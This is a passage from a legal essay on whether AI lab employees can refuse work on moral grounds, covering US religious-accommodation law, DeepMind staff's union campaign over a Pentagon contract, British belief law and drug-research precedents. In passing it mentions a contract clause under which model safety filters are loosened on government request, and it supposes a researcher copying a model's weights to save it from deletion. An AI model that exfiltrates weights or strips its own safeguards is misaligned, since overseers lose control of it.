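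In passages quoted in Roll Call's *Supreme Court broadens religious protections for workers* (2023), the Court also said that an employer faced with a request like Groff's cannot simply conclude that making other employees work overtime would be too burdensome, and must consider other options. Colleagues' dislike of a religion, or of accommodation itself, does not count as a hardship.

As of July 2026, the EEOC's published regulation still contained the old wording, "more than a de minimis cost", so an HR department that relied on it would be applying the wrong standard. In *Religious Liberty Protections for Federal Employees in Light of Recent Legal Developments*, the Department of Justice has told federal agencies to stop using that wording.

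The EEOC has applied *Groff* firmly in cases about schedules. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Rules for Broader Religious Accommodations in Federal Cases* describes a Muslim physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs who wanted Friday afternoons off to pray and offered to make up the hours from Monday to Thursday. The department refused, and the EEOC reversed that decision. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC dismissed the department's worries about patient care and colleagues' workload as speculative. The department had also let the employee take leave and compensatory time during four months of discussion, which made it difficult to argue that an accommodation was unworkable.

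Employers have done better in the appeals courts when the accommodation would have put other people at risk. In *Rodrique v. Hearst Communications* (2025), the First Circuit accepted that letting an unvaccinated news photographer keep working during the pandemic would have been an undue hardship because of the greater risk of infection. In *Petersen v. Snohomish Regional Fire and Rescue* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against firefighters who had refused the Covid vaccine. About a quarter of the department's firefighters had asked for exemptions, and the court considered the combined effect of these requests, including the danger of an outbreak among crews who lived and worked together.

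These rulings would help a lab that could show an accommodation made a model less safe, but not one that simply mentioned safety. The fire department had numbers and a recognised disease to support its case, while a lab would need to show which test would go undone and why nobody else could do it.

### The foundry worker and the tank turrets

The Supreme Court case that most resembles a dispute at an AI lab involved a worker who objected to making weapons. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana. When the company closed his department, it moved him to one that made turrets for military tanks. He looked for another position, found that every remaining department made weapons, and asked the company to lay him off. It refused, so he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits.

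In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Court ruled that Indiana had violated Thomas's right to exercise his religion freely. The state had pointed out that another Jehovah's Witness at the foundry saw nothing wrong with working on the turrets, and that Thomas himself was willing to produce steel that might end up in weapons. The Court found neither point relevant, because it was not for judges to decide whether Thomas had drawn the line in the right place.

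That part of the reasoning is useful to lab employees, who will often draw lines that look odd to others. An engineer might agree to maintain the computing cluster on which a model trains but refuse to write its training code, while a colleague of the same faith might do both without objection. Neither the engineer's distinction nor the colleague's disagreement with it shows that the engineer is insincere.

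The ruling in *Thomas* gives staff at private labs little direct protection, because the First Amendment restricts government. Thomas won his case against the state agency that had denied him unemployment benefits, and the Court did not order the foundry to give him different work or take him back. A private lab's duty to accommodate comes from Title VII and state law, and both let the lab argue that an accommodation would cause undue hardship. *Thomas* was also limited to beliefs rooted in religion, so it is of little help to someone who leaves a lab for secular reasons.

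### A tester who believes models can suffer

Suppose a tester at a lab in San Francisco spends about a tenth of her time trying to provoke signs of distress in models, for example by threatening them with deletion. She has come to believe that models can suffer, so she asks to stop running these tests and offers to do more of her team's other work.

The lab cannot defeat the employee's request by arguing that models feel nothing. Under *Seeger*, the truth of her belief is not open to question, so Suleyman's case against machine consciousness would be irrelevant even if it were conclusive. Her request depends on how the belief functions in her life. Her case would be stronger if she had turned down similar work before, or had given up meat years ago on the same principle that it is wrong to hurt anything that might feel. Raising the belief for the first time when the tests became tedious would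 weaken it.

A tester whose objection follows from her religious faith can meet this step fairly easily. Lemoine, who accused Google of religious discrimination, had said he reached his view of LaMDA as a priest. A secular tester has to rely on the EEOC's wording about moral beliefs, and two cases about vegans suggest how uncertain that is. In *Chenzira v. Cincinnati Children's Hospital* (2012), a federal court in Ohio refused to dismiss the claim of a hospital worker who had declined a flu vaccine because of her veganism, finding it plausible that she held her belief with the strength of a religious one. But in *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), a California appeals court decided that a strict vegan who refused a vaccine grown in chicken embryos had no religious creed under state law, because the moral code, though sincere, was limited to valuing animal life.

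The tester's belief is about as narrow as Friedman's, so she would probably do better under federal law. No reported decision appears to address a belief that AI systems can suffer.

Many people who worry about model welfare think only that models might have experiences. A tester who puts the chance at 15% can still be certain that taking that risk would be wrong, and the duty she feels can be as strong as any religious one. A judge might accept that, or might conclude from her estimate that the dispute is about science. She would be wise to explain the duty before she mentions the probability.

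She can easily show a conflict between her beliefs and her job, because the lab assigns her the tests, but that conflict covers only her own part in them. If she also demands that nobody run distress tests, or that the lab ask the model's consent, she is asking the company to change its research, and Title VII doesn't entitle her to that. It also doesn't protect her if she gives the transcripts to a journalist.

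A short written message would be enough for an employee to notify the lab that she objects to taking part in certain tests. She should identify the tests, explain that taking part would violate a deep moral or religious conviction, and say what other work she can do. If she tells her manager only that the tests are badly designed, she has made a technical criticism, which gives the lab no reason to look for an accommodation.

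The obvious solution is a swap in which another tester takes the distress tests and she takes some of that person's work. The lab might also move her to tests for bias or software vulnerabilities. Letting her run a milder version of the same tests would be a poor solution, because she would still be doing what she thinks is wrong. If a swap is available, the lab should not transfer her to a less important team where she will receive smaller equity grants, since the regulation calls for the option that disadvantages her least. The lab isn't entitled to refuse the arrangement just because her colleagues find it irritating.

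The distress tests take up a tenth of her time and colleagues are available to run them, so the lab would struggle to prove undue hardship. The lab's case could be stronger if she were one of two people with access to an unreleased model and the tests had to finish before its release. It would be stronger still if the lab had hired her mainly to run the tests. Even then, the lab would have to consider a transfer before dismissing her.

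So the tester probably has a good claim if her belief counts as religious, which is the hardest thing for a secular tester to show. A sensible lab would arrange the swap without making her prove it. The swap would cost very little, and the alternative is to argue in court about whether an employee who was willing to do nine tenths of her job has a serious moral objection to the rest.

### "This technology may kill everyone"

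An employee who refuses work because they believe frontier AI may kill everyone usually has a weaker claim to accommodation than one with a religious objection. Much of the employee's objection is a factual prediction, and several courts have refused to treat such predictions as religion, even when someone acts on them with great moral seriousness.

The leading example is *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017). Paul Fallon, who worked in psychiatric intake at a hospital near Philadelphia, refused a flu vaccine and explained why in a 22-page essay. He believed that people should not harm their own bodies and that the vaccine might do more harm than good. The hospital dismissed him. The Third Circuit asked whether his beliefs dealt with fundamental and ultimate questions, formed a comprehensive system, and had outward signs such as services or clergy. It concluded that he was simply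 worried about the vaccine's effects on his health and doubted the accepted medical view. One moral commandment attached to a medical opinion was not enough to make his beliefs religious, although the judges accepted that objections to vaccines can form part of a wider religious faith.

A divided Ninth Circuit panel took a similar approach in *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2025). A Christian employee of an Oregon hospital objected to nasal swab tests because she believed that a chemical on the swabs caused cancer and that her faith required her to protect her body. The majority treated the belief about the chemical as secular and upheld the dismissal of her claim. This decision is the more important one for a lab in San Francisco because the Ninth Circuit covers California.

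The Seventh Circuit has been more generous. In *Passarella v. Aspirus* (2024), it allowed claims by health workers who combined religious objections to the Covid vaccine with doubts about its safety, and held that the secular reasons did not cancel the religious ones. This is closer to *Welsh*, where a man's objection to killing counted as religious despite his political opinions. It also seems the better reading, since nearly every moral objection rests partly on factual beliefs.

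An AI worker's chances therefore depend heavily on the content of the belief. A worker who says "I think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, so we should wait until our monitoring improves" is making a judgement about risk, and would presumably return to work once the monitoring improved. "I may not take part in gambling with other people's lives, whatever the odds" is much closer to Welsh's refusal to take part in killing. An employee who has organised much of their life around that principle has a serious argument under the EEOC's definition. They would probably still lose under *Fallon*, because a single principle about risk is not a comprehensive system of belief.

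A religious objection would have a stronger legal claim. An employee might believe that building a superhuman mind usurps the place of God, and a court could not ask whether that belief is true. The uncomfortable result is that a colleague with better evidence of danger but no religious objection might have a weaker right to different duties.

Someone whose fear of catastrophe counts as religious still needs an accommodation that would work. An engineer who objects only to training models for offensive hacking can often move to another team. But an engineer who thinks it wrong to contribute to frontier AI at all is in the position Thomas was in at the foundry, and a lab could probably show that keeping them would be an undue hardship.

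Government enforcement is also unlikely to help lab workers with unusual moral beliefs about AI soon. The EEOC has made religious discrimination a priority under its chair, Andrea Lucas, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a focus on antisemitism and what the agency calls "Anti-Christian Bias". These workers will probably need private lawyers.

### California's rules and the secular objector

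California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers employers with five or more employees and is more protective than federal law in several ways. It defines undue hardship as "significant difficulty or expense", a standard that Groff's lawyers wanted for federal law and the Supreme Court declined to adopt. It expressly forbids retaliation against someone for requesting a religious accommodation, even if the employer was right to refuse the request. Federal law is less clear, and the Eighth Circuit held in 2018 that asking for an accommodation did not by itself count as opposing discrimination. California also gives employees three years to file a complaint with the state agency, compared with 300 days to file a federal charge in California. It does not apply the federal cap on damages, which for the largest employers limits compensatory and punitive damages to a combined $300,000, on top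 of lost pay.

But only employees whose beliefs qualify get these advantages, and *Friedman* makes it harder for secular employees in California to qualify. A secular objector may therefore have to choose between federal law, whose definition might include them, and state law, which has better remedies but probably doesn't cover them.

Other California laws protect employees regardless of religion. The state's Labor Code bars employers from controlling employees' political activities or threatening to fire them over those activities. This could protect an engineer who campaigns for a law to slow AI development, but it doesn't excuse the engineer from working on a training run. California also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. That would protect someone who refused a manager's order to falsify a safety report required by statute, but not someone who refused reckless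 work that was lawful.

Federal labour law may help employees who act together. It lets most private-sector employees who are not supervisors jointly protest about their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This clearly covers a group that objects to compulsory overtime before a model release, but probably not one that objects to the release because it endangers humanity, unless the members can connect the danger to their own working conditions.

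Apart from these rules, a secular objector who wants to refuse lawful work depends on what the lab has promised in its contracts or policies, and on their own bargaining power. Independent contractors, including some of the people who label disturbing model outputs, have even less protection, because Title VII's duty to accommodate generally does not cover them.

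## DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse, and British belief law

Google DeepMind staff in London are asking, through two trade unions, for a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which is more than the law requires. British law already gives some of them part of that right, because it protects secular convictions more readily than American law does. But it has no general rule that an employer must find other work for someone whose beliefs conflict with the job.

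### The Pentagon agreement and the union bid

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others made similar agreements, and OpenAI's had already led one senior employee to resign. Only Anthropic refused, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google's contract states that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust the models' safety settings and filters when the government asks.

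More than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. In early May, DeepMind staff in London asked management to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition means that an employer agrees to negotiate with a union representing a defined group of staff, in this case roughly 1,000 people.

The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the request. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) describes this as a vote by DeepMind's UK workers, but Nolan makes clear that only CWU members took part. It is hard to infer much about the views of other staff without knowing how many members there were.

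The staff made four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of a company pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

Of the staff's demands, only the right to refuse is conscientious objection in the strict sense, since it would let employees withhold their own labour without deciding what the company sells. The other demands would change who Google sells to or give somebody outside management a say in that choice.

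The CWU also said that its campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. This goes further than refusing a military project, because the strikers would be withholding work that Google needs for all its customers. Most people who improve Gemini are not working for the Pentagon, though the Pentagon benefits from what they do.

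Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, stopped work on her own the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using a combination of sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October. Using sick leave as a protest is risky for the employee and leaves the manager unaware of the objection. A formal right to refuse would have given her a more honest way to raise it. Liguori later told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that AI companies could not afford strikes, but she did not suggest that one was close.

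### Google's reply and the limits of recognition

Google answered in a letter on 19 May. It declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.

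The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. In Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, a CWU official complains that managers had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. As of 1 December the ballot had not taken place. If more staff vote yes than no, Steinhorn reports, the unions will negotiate for 1,200 people.

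Even a large majority for union recognition would not give staff the right to refuse. The statutory scheme requires the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind now relies on this limit, and it seems to be right about what the law can force it to discuss. On an earlier campaign page, *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, Unite asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and complains about layoffs, reorganisations and performance reviews. Recognition would give staff a permanent negotiating body that could press for a refusal clause, but Google could keep saying no.

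Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement is weak evidence that Google has become more favourable to unions.

### From Project Maven to the sit-ins

Older Google employees remember when protest worked. In 2018 about 4,000 staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

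Google responded very differently in April 2024, when staff occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total, saying each had helped disrupt its offices. The organisers said some of those dismissed had been bystanders.

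In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its principles. Bot Mutiny dates the union drive at DeepMind from this change. Google had written the principles alone and could delete them without staff's agreement, so staff had reason to respond to the broken promise by asking for a contractual clause, which would be harder to remove quietly.

Employees disagree about how much leverage they still have. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position since 2018. The DeepMind staff who spoke to Steinhorn said their skills were scarce and that the lab had avoided layoffs for years because it feared losing people. Both accounts may be true if a London researcher is much harder to replace than the average Google employee.

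### Alex Turner's attempt at persuasion

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside and published an account of the effort after he resigned. He thought Google would ignore petitions, sit-ins and even the departure of a hundred ordinary engineers, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. He put most of his hope in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

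Some of Turner's efforts worked. His posts on an internal discussion channel drew more than 100 supportive reactions, which he used to find signers for a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. About 250 people signed within a day or two. In March, Dean and other Google staff signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times later reported that some officials had been wary of relying on Google since Maven, and that the brief had added to their doubts.

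Turner also drafted a 25-page policy that Google could offer the Pentagon as an alternative. It required human control whenever a weapon selected and attacked a target, and it barred using AI to profile people from bulk data unless they were already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on defence contracts. Management could overrule it but would have to disclose this in an annual report to the company's AI staff.

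On 1 April Turner sent the policy to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Members of their teams seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Senior managers assured him that Google would not sign an agreement allowing all lawful uses. Google signed one before the end of the month, and Turner found out from a private chat group. He left because he felt he could not stay in good conscience.

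Turner gives one side of the story and leaves out most of what people told him privately, so readers can't check his belief that Dean could have stopped the deal. Because the contract has no binding limits, he infers that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean might have threatened to and still not gotten the limits. The account better supports a narrower criticism, that nobody at Google had to answer the proposal before the company signed the contract.

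Google's internal reviewers could still block some military projects. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers knew what that product was for, but an agreement that permits any lawful purpose gives them very little to assess, because the customer can choose the uses later and keep them secret.

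### Which protests the law protects

Google's American staff have some protection when they protest together, because section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), it extended protection to a newsletter about minimum-wage politics, but warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees. A protest purely against a weapons contract could easily be unprotected for that reason.

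Workers can also lose their legal protection because of how they protest. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its buildings, which is an obvious problem for people who occupied Google's offices. In 1953 the Court let a television station dismiss technicians whose leaflets attacked its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. The National Labor Relations Board also generally denies protection to partial strikes, in which employees stay at work and on pay but refuse some of their duties. American staff who refused only their Gemini tasks would therefore risk losing protection.

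British law similarly distinguishes protests about work from protests about politics. A union that calls a strike is normally protected from being sued only if its members have approved the strike in a ballot and the strike furthers a "trade dispute", meaning a dispute mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

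DeepMind staff are asking for a term of this kind. A strike for the right to refuse military work would therefore be legally safer than a strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract. It would still not be completely safe, because a law lord later warned that unions cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute simply by demanding a contract term about it. A court would ask whether the union really cared about its members' duties or mainly wanted to end the deal.

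### What counts as a belief

An employee who acts alone must rely on discrimination law. Section 10 of the Equality Act 2010 protects "any religious or philosophical belief", and the lack of one. The protection starts when someone applies for a job, and compensation is not capped.

Tribunals decide whether a secular conviction qualifies by using five criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at a property company and said it had selected him for redundancy because of his views on climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a philosophical belief must meet these conditions:

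- the person genuinely holds it;
- it is a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of the available information;
- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- it has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance;
- it is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

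British law can protect a belief that is not a complete system of thought. Paul Fallon's objection to a flu vaccine failed in Pennsylvania partly because it was a single moral principle, but a British tribunal would not reject a belief for that reason alone.

### The belief that AI systems may deserve moral consideration

The closest precedent is a case about ethical veganism. The League Against Cruel Sports, an animal welfare charity, dismissed the zoologist Jordi Casamitjana after he told colleagues that its pension fund invested in companies that tested on animals. The charity said the reason was misconduct. In January 2020 an employment tribunal found that his ethical veganism was a philosophical belief. The belief affected far more than his diet. For example, he would walk short distances instead of taking a bus that might hit insects or birds.

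*Casamitjana* is persuasive but not binding authority for a model-welfare objector. A first-instance tribunal decided it, and the charity had already conceded that ethical veganism qualified. A California appeals court reached the opposite result for a strict vegan in *Friedman*. The contrast suggests that a secular objector has stronger legal protection in London than in San Francisco.

Suppose a DeepMind researcher believes it is wrong to inflict apparent distress on any system that might be able to feel it. She could show that her belief was genuine in much the same way as an American employee, through how she has lived and what she has refused before. An employer's objection that the treatment of software has nothing to do with "human life and behaviour" would probably be weak, because veganism is also about how people should treat beings that aren't human.

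The belief would also need to be cogent enough. One tribunal decided that a police intelligence analyst's belief that governments had staged terrorist attacks on their own people was not. The researcher could cite a serious philosophical literature and Anthropic's own statement that it is unsure whether its models are moral patients, but a firm conviction that a particular chatbot is a captive person would be harder to defend.

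Her greatest difficulty may be that a tribunal could treat her estimate of the chance that models are conscious as an opinion based on present information rather than a belief. So, like the tester in San Francisco, she should base her claim on the duty to avoid cruelty under uncertainty, which would still apply if the estimate changed.

Some versions of the belief would not qualify for protection. In *Miles v Royal Veterinary College*, a tribunal refused to protect an animal-rights belief that included a duty to break the law, for example by trespassing to remove suffering animals. A tribunal would presumably also refuse to protect a researcher's belief that they were morally bound to copy a model's weights to save it from deletion.

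### The belief that AI threatens humanity

The condition about present information is a bigger obstacle here. It comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who asked to be excused from cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples. He said there was too little evidence that such placements were good for children. In 2007 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was an opinion about the state of the evidence and not a philosophical belief. A researcher who says "we don't yet know how to monitor these models, so we should wait" is making the same kind of argument.

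Yet Nicholson's belief also depended on a scientific prediction. He thought humanity was heading towards catastrophic climate change and that everyone therefore had a moral duty to live in a way that would prevent it. He had given up flying and renovated his home to use less energy. His employer argued that views based on science could not qualify, but the appeal tribunal disagreed. The same belief about uncontrolled AI instead of climate change would have nearly the same structure.

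The difference between a forecast and a moral principle therefore matters in Britain as it does in America. A forecast of disaster probably won't qualify for protection by itself, but a belief that it is wrong to risk human survival has a fair chance, particularly if the employee has made sacrifices for it. A tribunal might still distinguish *Grainger* because climate science is more settled than forecasts about AI. But the criteria require cogency rather than proof, and the heads of several AI labs have warned of catastrophe.

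The objection that started the DeepMind campaign can be divided in the same way, though the same employee may well hold both parts. A conviction that no machine should ever decide to kill a person looks like a philosophical belief, while a complaint that the Pentagon contract has weak safeguards looks like an opinion about the contract.

### When the employer objects to how staff express a belief

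British law can protect people from dismissal over beliefs that others find offensive. Maya Forstater, a researcher at the think tank CGD Europe, lost her position after posting that sex is immutable and that trans women are not women. A tribunal first ruled that her belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed this in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), holding that only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism, or ones that espouse violence or hatred in the gravest forms, fail this test. She later won her case. After *Forstater*, a lab could not plausibly argue that a belief in machine suffering is too absurd or embarrassing to tolerate.

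*Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025) concerns what employees do or say because of a protected belief. Kristie Higgs worked in pastoral care at a secondary school and shared Facebook posts criticising teaching about same-sex marriage and gender. The school dismissed Higgs after a parent complained. The Court of Appeal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful discrimination.

Under *Higgs*, an employer may not dismiss someone merely for expressing a protected belief that the employer or a third party dislikes. It may act if the way they expressed the belief was objectively objectionable, but it must then show that its response was proportionate. The court thought Higgs's dismissal was clearly disproportionate because she had mostly shared other people's words, her personal account did not mention the school, and nobody suggested that she had treated pupils badly.

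A DeepMind engineer who writes on a personal account that autonomous weapons are evil and that the company should not supply them would have a fairly strong case if the belief qualifies for protection. The case would be weaker if the engineer named and abused colleagues or appeared to speak for Google. Publishing confidential test results would raise a separate issue, because an employer can enforce confidentiality whatever an employee believes. If Blake Lemoine had worked in London, a tribunal would have had to decide whether Google dismissed him for saying that LaMDA was a person or for giving a journalist access to it.

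DeepMind's contracts may discourage such criticism anyway. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Liguori publicised a clause that bars staff for life from disparaging the company, though Google says it does not apply the clause to former employees and has changed the contracts of new employees.

### Refusing a task

A protected belief does not give an employee the right to different work. British employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled employees, but they have no equivalent duty for religion or belief. American law gives more protection here, at least to employees whose beliefs qualify as religious.

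A British employee who refuses a task because of a belief usually has to claim indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act. The claim challenges a rule that the employer applies to everyone, such as "all evaluators run distress tests". The employee must show that the rule puts people who share the belief, including the employee, at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

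People with unusual beliefs can lose an indirect discrimination claim because the law requires a group that shares the belief. In *Gray v Mulberry*, a market support assistant at the fashion company refused to sign a contract about copyright because she believed in an author's right to own her work. Her indirect discrimination claim failed partly because there was no evidence that anybody else shared the belief. The first researcher to refuse a distress test might have the same problem. An objector to military AI at DeepMind could point to the hundreds of colleagues who signed letters, though a signature does not prove that the signer holds the same philosophical belief.

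Most cases about refusing work are decided on proportionality. Lillian Ladele, a Christian registrar in London, would not conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. She swapped duties with colleagues for a while, until her council, Islington, insisted that she take part. The Court of Appeal ruled for the council in 2009 because requiring all its registrars to serve the public without discrimination was a legitimate policy. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that result in *Eweida and Others v United Kingdom* (2013). It also said that courts should weigh an employee's freedom to change jobs as one factor, not as a complete answer to the claim.

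A lab would need a different aim from Islington's, since an employee who refuses to tune a model for the Pentagon is not turning away members of the public because of who they are. The aim could be meeting a contract deadline or limiting the number of people with access to classified work. The lab would then have to explain why giving the work to a colleague would not serve that aim just as well. If ten colleagues were able and willing to do the job, insisting that the objector do it would look more like a test of loyalty.

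As in America, the employee may often get different work if somebody else can easily do the task. But the British route is slower and less predictable, because the employee has to prove that the belief qualifies for protection, find others who share it and wait for a tribunal to weigh the employer's reasons.

### A refusal clause and the fear of a staff veto

A clause in a collective agreement would avoid most of these steps. Staff could use it without proving that their objection was a philosophical belief rather than an opinion, or that anybody else shared it. They would also know before refusing whether they were protected. The clause would help managers too, since they could plan around open objections, which they could not do with Liguori's sick leave.

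Critics can reply that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and that a company's directors should decide which lawful contracts it accepts. Google has publicly said it is proud to support national security. If enough specialists refused, they could block a contract that the government and the directors had approved. Some staff see their leverage this way. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had always worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Pentagon officials already worried that Google might withdraw again, as it had in 2018, and a refusal clause would give them another reason to worry.

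An individual right to refuse doesn't give staff a veto as long as the company can find other people willing to do the work, and a firm as large as Google usually can. If hardly anyone with the necessary skills is willing, management has learned something important about the project, and many of those people might resign without the clause. The fear of a veto is much more justified for research strikes, which are meant to stop work that other people want to continue. It would also apply to an ethics body that could block contracts, but the staff could ask for one that only advises, as Turner did.

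The harder problem is deciding what counts as military work. In 2018 a Google engineer could refuse Project Maven and work on something else. But Gemini is a general-purpose model, and an improvement in its reasoning may help a student and a targeting officer equally. Steinhorn reports that the organisers want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that "may enable" indiscriminate killing or surveillance. Taken literally, this wording could cover most of what DeepMind does, while a clause limited to projects with "military" in the title might cover almost nothing.

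A workable clause would name the tasks employees could refuse. One could be adjusting safety settings and filters at the government's request, which the Pentagon contract requires Google to help with. Others could be installing models on classified networks or testing them for choosing targets. Everyone would still train the general model. The clause could also require notice, so that nobody walked out halfway through a safety-critical job, and protect objectors' pay and promotion. The idea has some precedent outside the technology industry. German courts have had to balance an employer's instructions against conscience in the case of research physicians who refused to work on a drug with a possible wartime use.

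Such a clause would satisfy employees who object only to doing the work themselves. It probably wouldn't have persuaded Turner or Liguori to stay, because they objected to working for a company that had signed the deal.

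## Researchers who refused drug trials, war-related research and animal experiments

DeepMind staff are asking for a right to refuse work. This would be new at an AI lab, but researchers in other fields have been refusing work for decades. An American court gave very little protection to a physician who refused to help develop a medicine for children. German employers must consider an employee's conscience when they assign work, and Italian law lets laboratory staff opt out of animal experiments by filling in a form.

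### Grace Pierce and the saccharin formula

The best-known American case is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1980. Grace Pierce, a physician, ran one of the three main sections of Ortho's medical research department. She had signed only a secrecy agreement, so she was an at-will employee. In spring 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing liquid loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But by late March everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division had told them to.

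Ortho next needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the drug on people. In April, Pierce told the team in a memo that she thought Ortho had no justification for applying while the safety of saccharin was in dispute. In May she told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose others. Her salary would have stayed the same, but after a meeting in June she wrote that her superiors doubted her competence and considered her "non-promotable". She resigned the next day and sued, arguing that Ortho had forced her out.

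The court used the case to create an exception to at-will employment. A New Jersey employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". That policy can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some instances, a professional code of ethics, but not from the employee's personal morals.

The court discussed two earlier cases that show the difference. An X-ray technician who refused to perform catheterisations had a claim because technicians could not legally perform them. A Colorado nurse refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for the patients, but she had no claim because she could point only to general principles in a licensing statute.

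Pierce lost under the new rule by six votes to one. She had called saccharin controversial but had not said it was harmful, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The majority thought the oath's promise never to do harm was too general to forbid laboratory work and an application to the FDA, neither of which exposed any patient to the drug. It also feared "chaos" in drug research if one doctor could determine, on grounds of conscience, whether a project continued. It said the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug on people anyway.

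Justice Morris Pashman agreed with the rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. Several detailed codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, restrict risky experiments on people. Pierce had not cited them, but she could hardly have known she needed to, since the court had only just announced the rule. Pashman also objected to the majority's view that she had acted too early, asking whether she should have waited until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose.

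Pashman's argument about chaos was better than the majority's. Pierce had asked only to stop doing the work herself, and Ortho reassigned staff and carried on. The majority was more convincing when it described the dispute as a disagreement between doctors about an uncertain risk, which the FDA existed to settle. An engineer who refuses a training run because the monitoring might be inadequate would have the same difficulty as Pierce, and would probably lose in New Jersey. But the majority's reasoning is less reassuring at an AI lab, because no American agency has to approve a training run in the way the FDA approves a drug trial, so if the engineer gives way, there may be nobody outside the company to catch the mistake.

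Ortho's first response was reasonable: it offered Pierce other projects at the same pay. The arrangement failed when her managers combined the offer with criticism of her competence and prospects. Their complaints about her work may have been genuine, but the court never had to decide whether they were. A manager who reassigns an objector and raises performance problems at the same meeting encourages the employee to think the two are connected.

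### What engineering and computing codes say

*Pierce* gives professional codes some legal importance, so the provisions on refusing work in engineers' and programmers' codes matter. One of the clearest is from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members must not complete, sign or seal plans that fail to meet applicable engineering standards. If an employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

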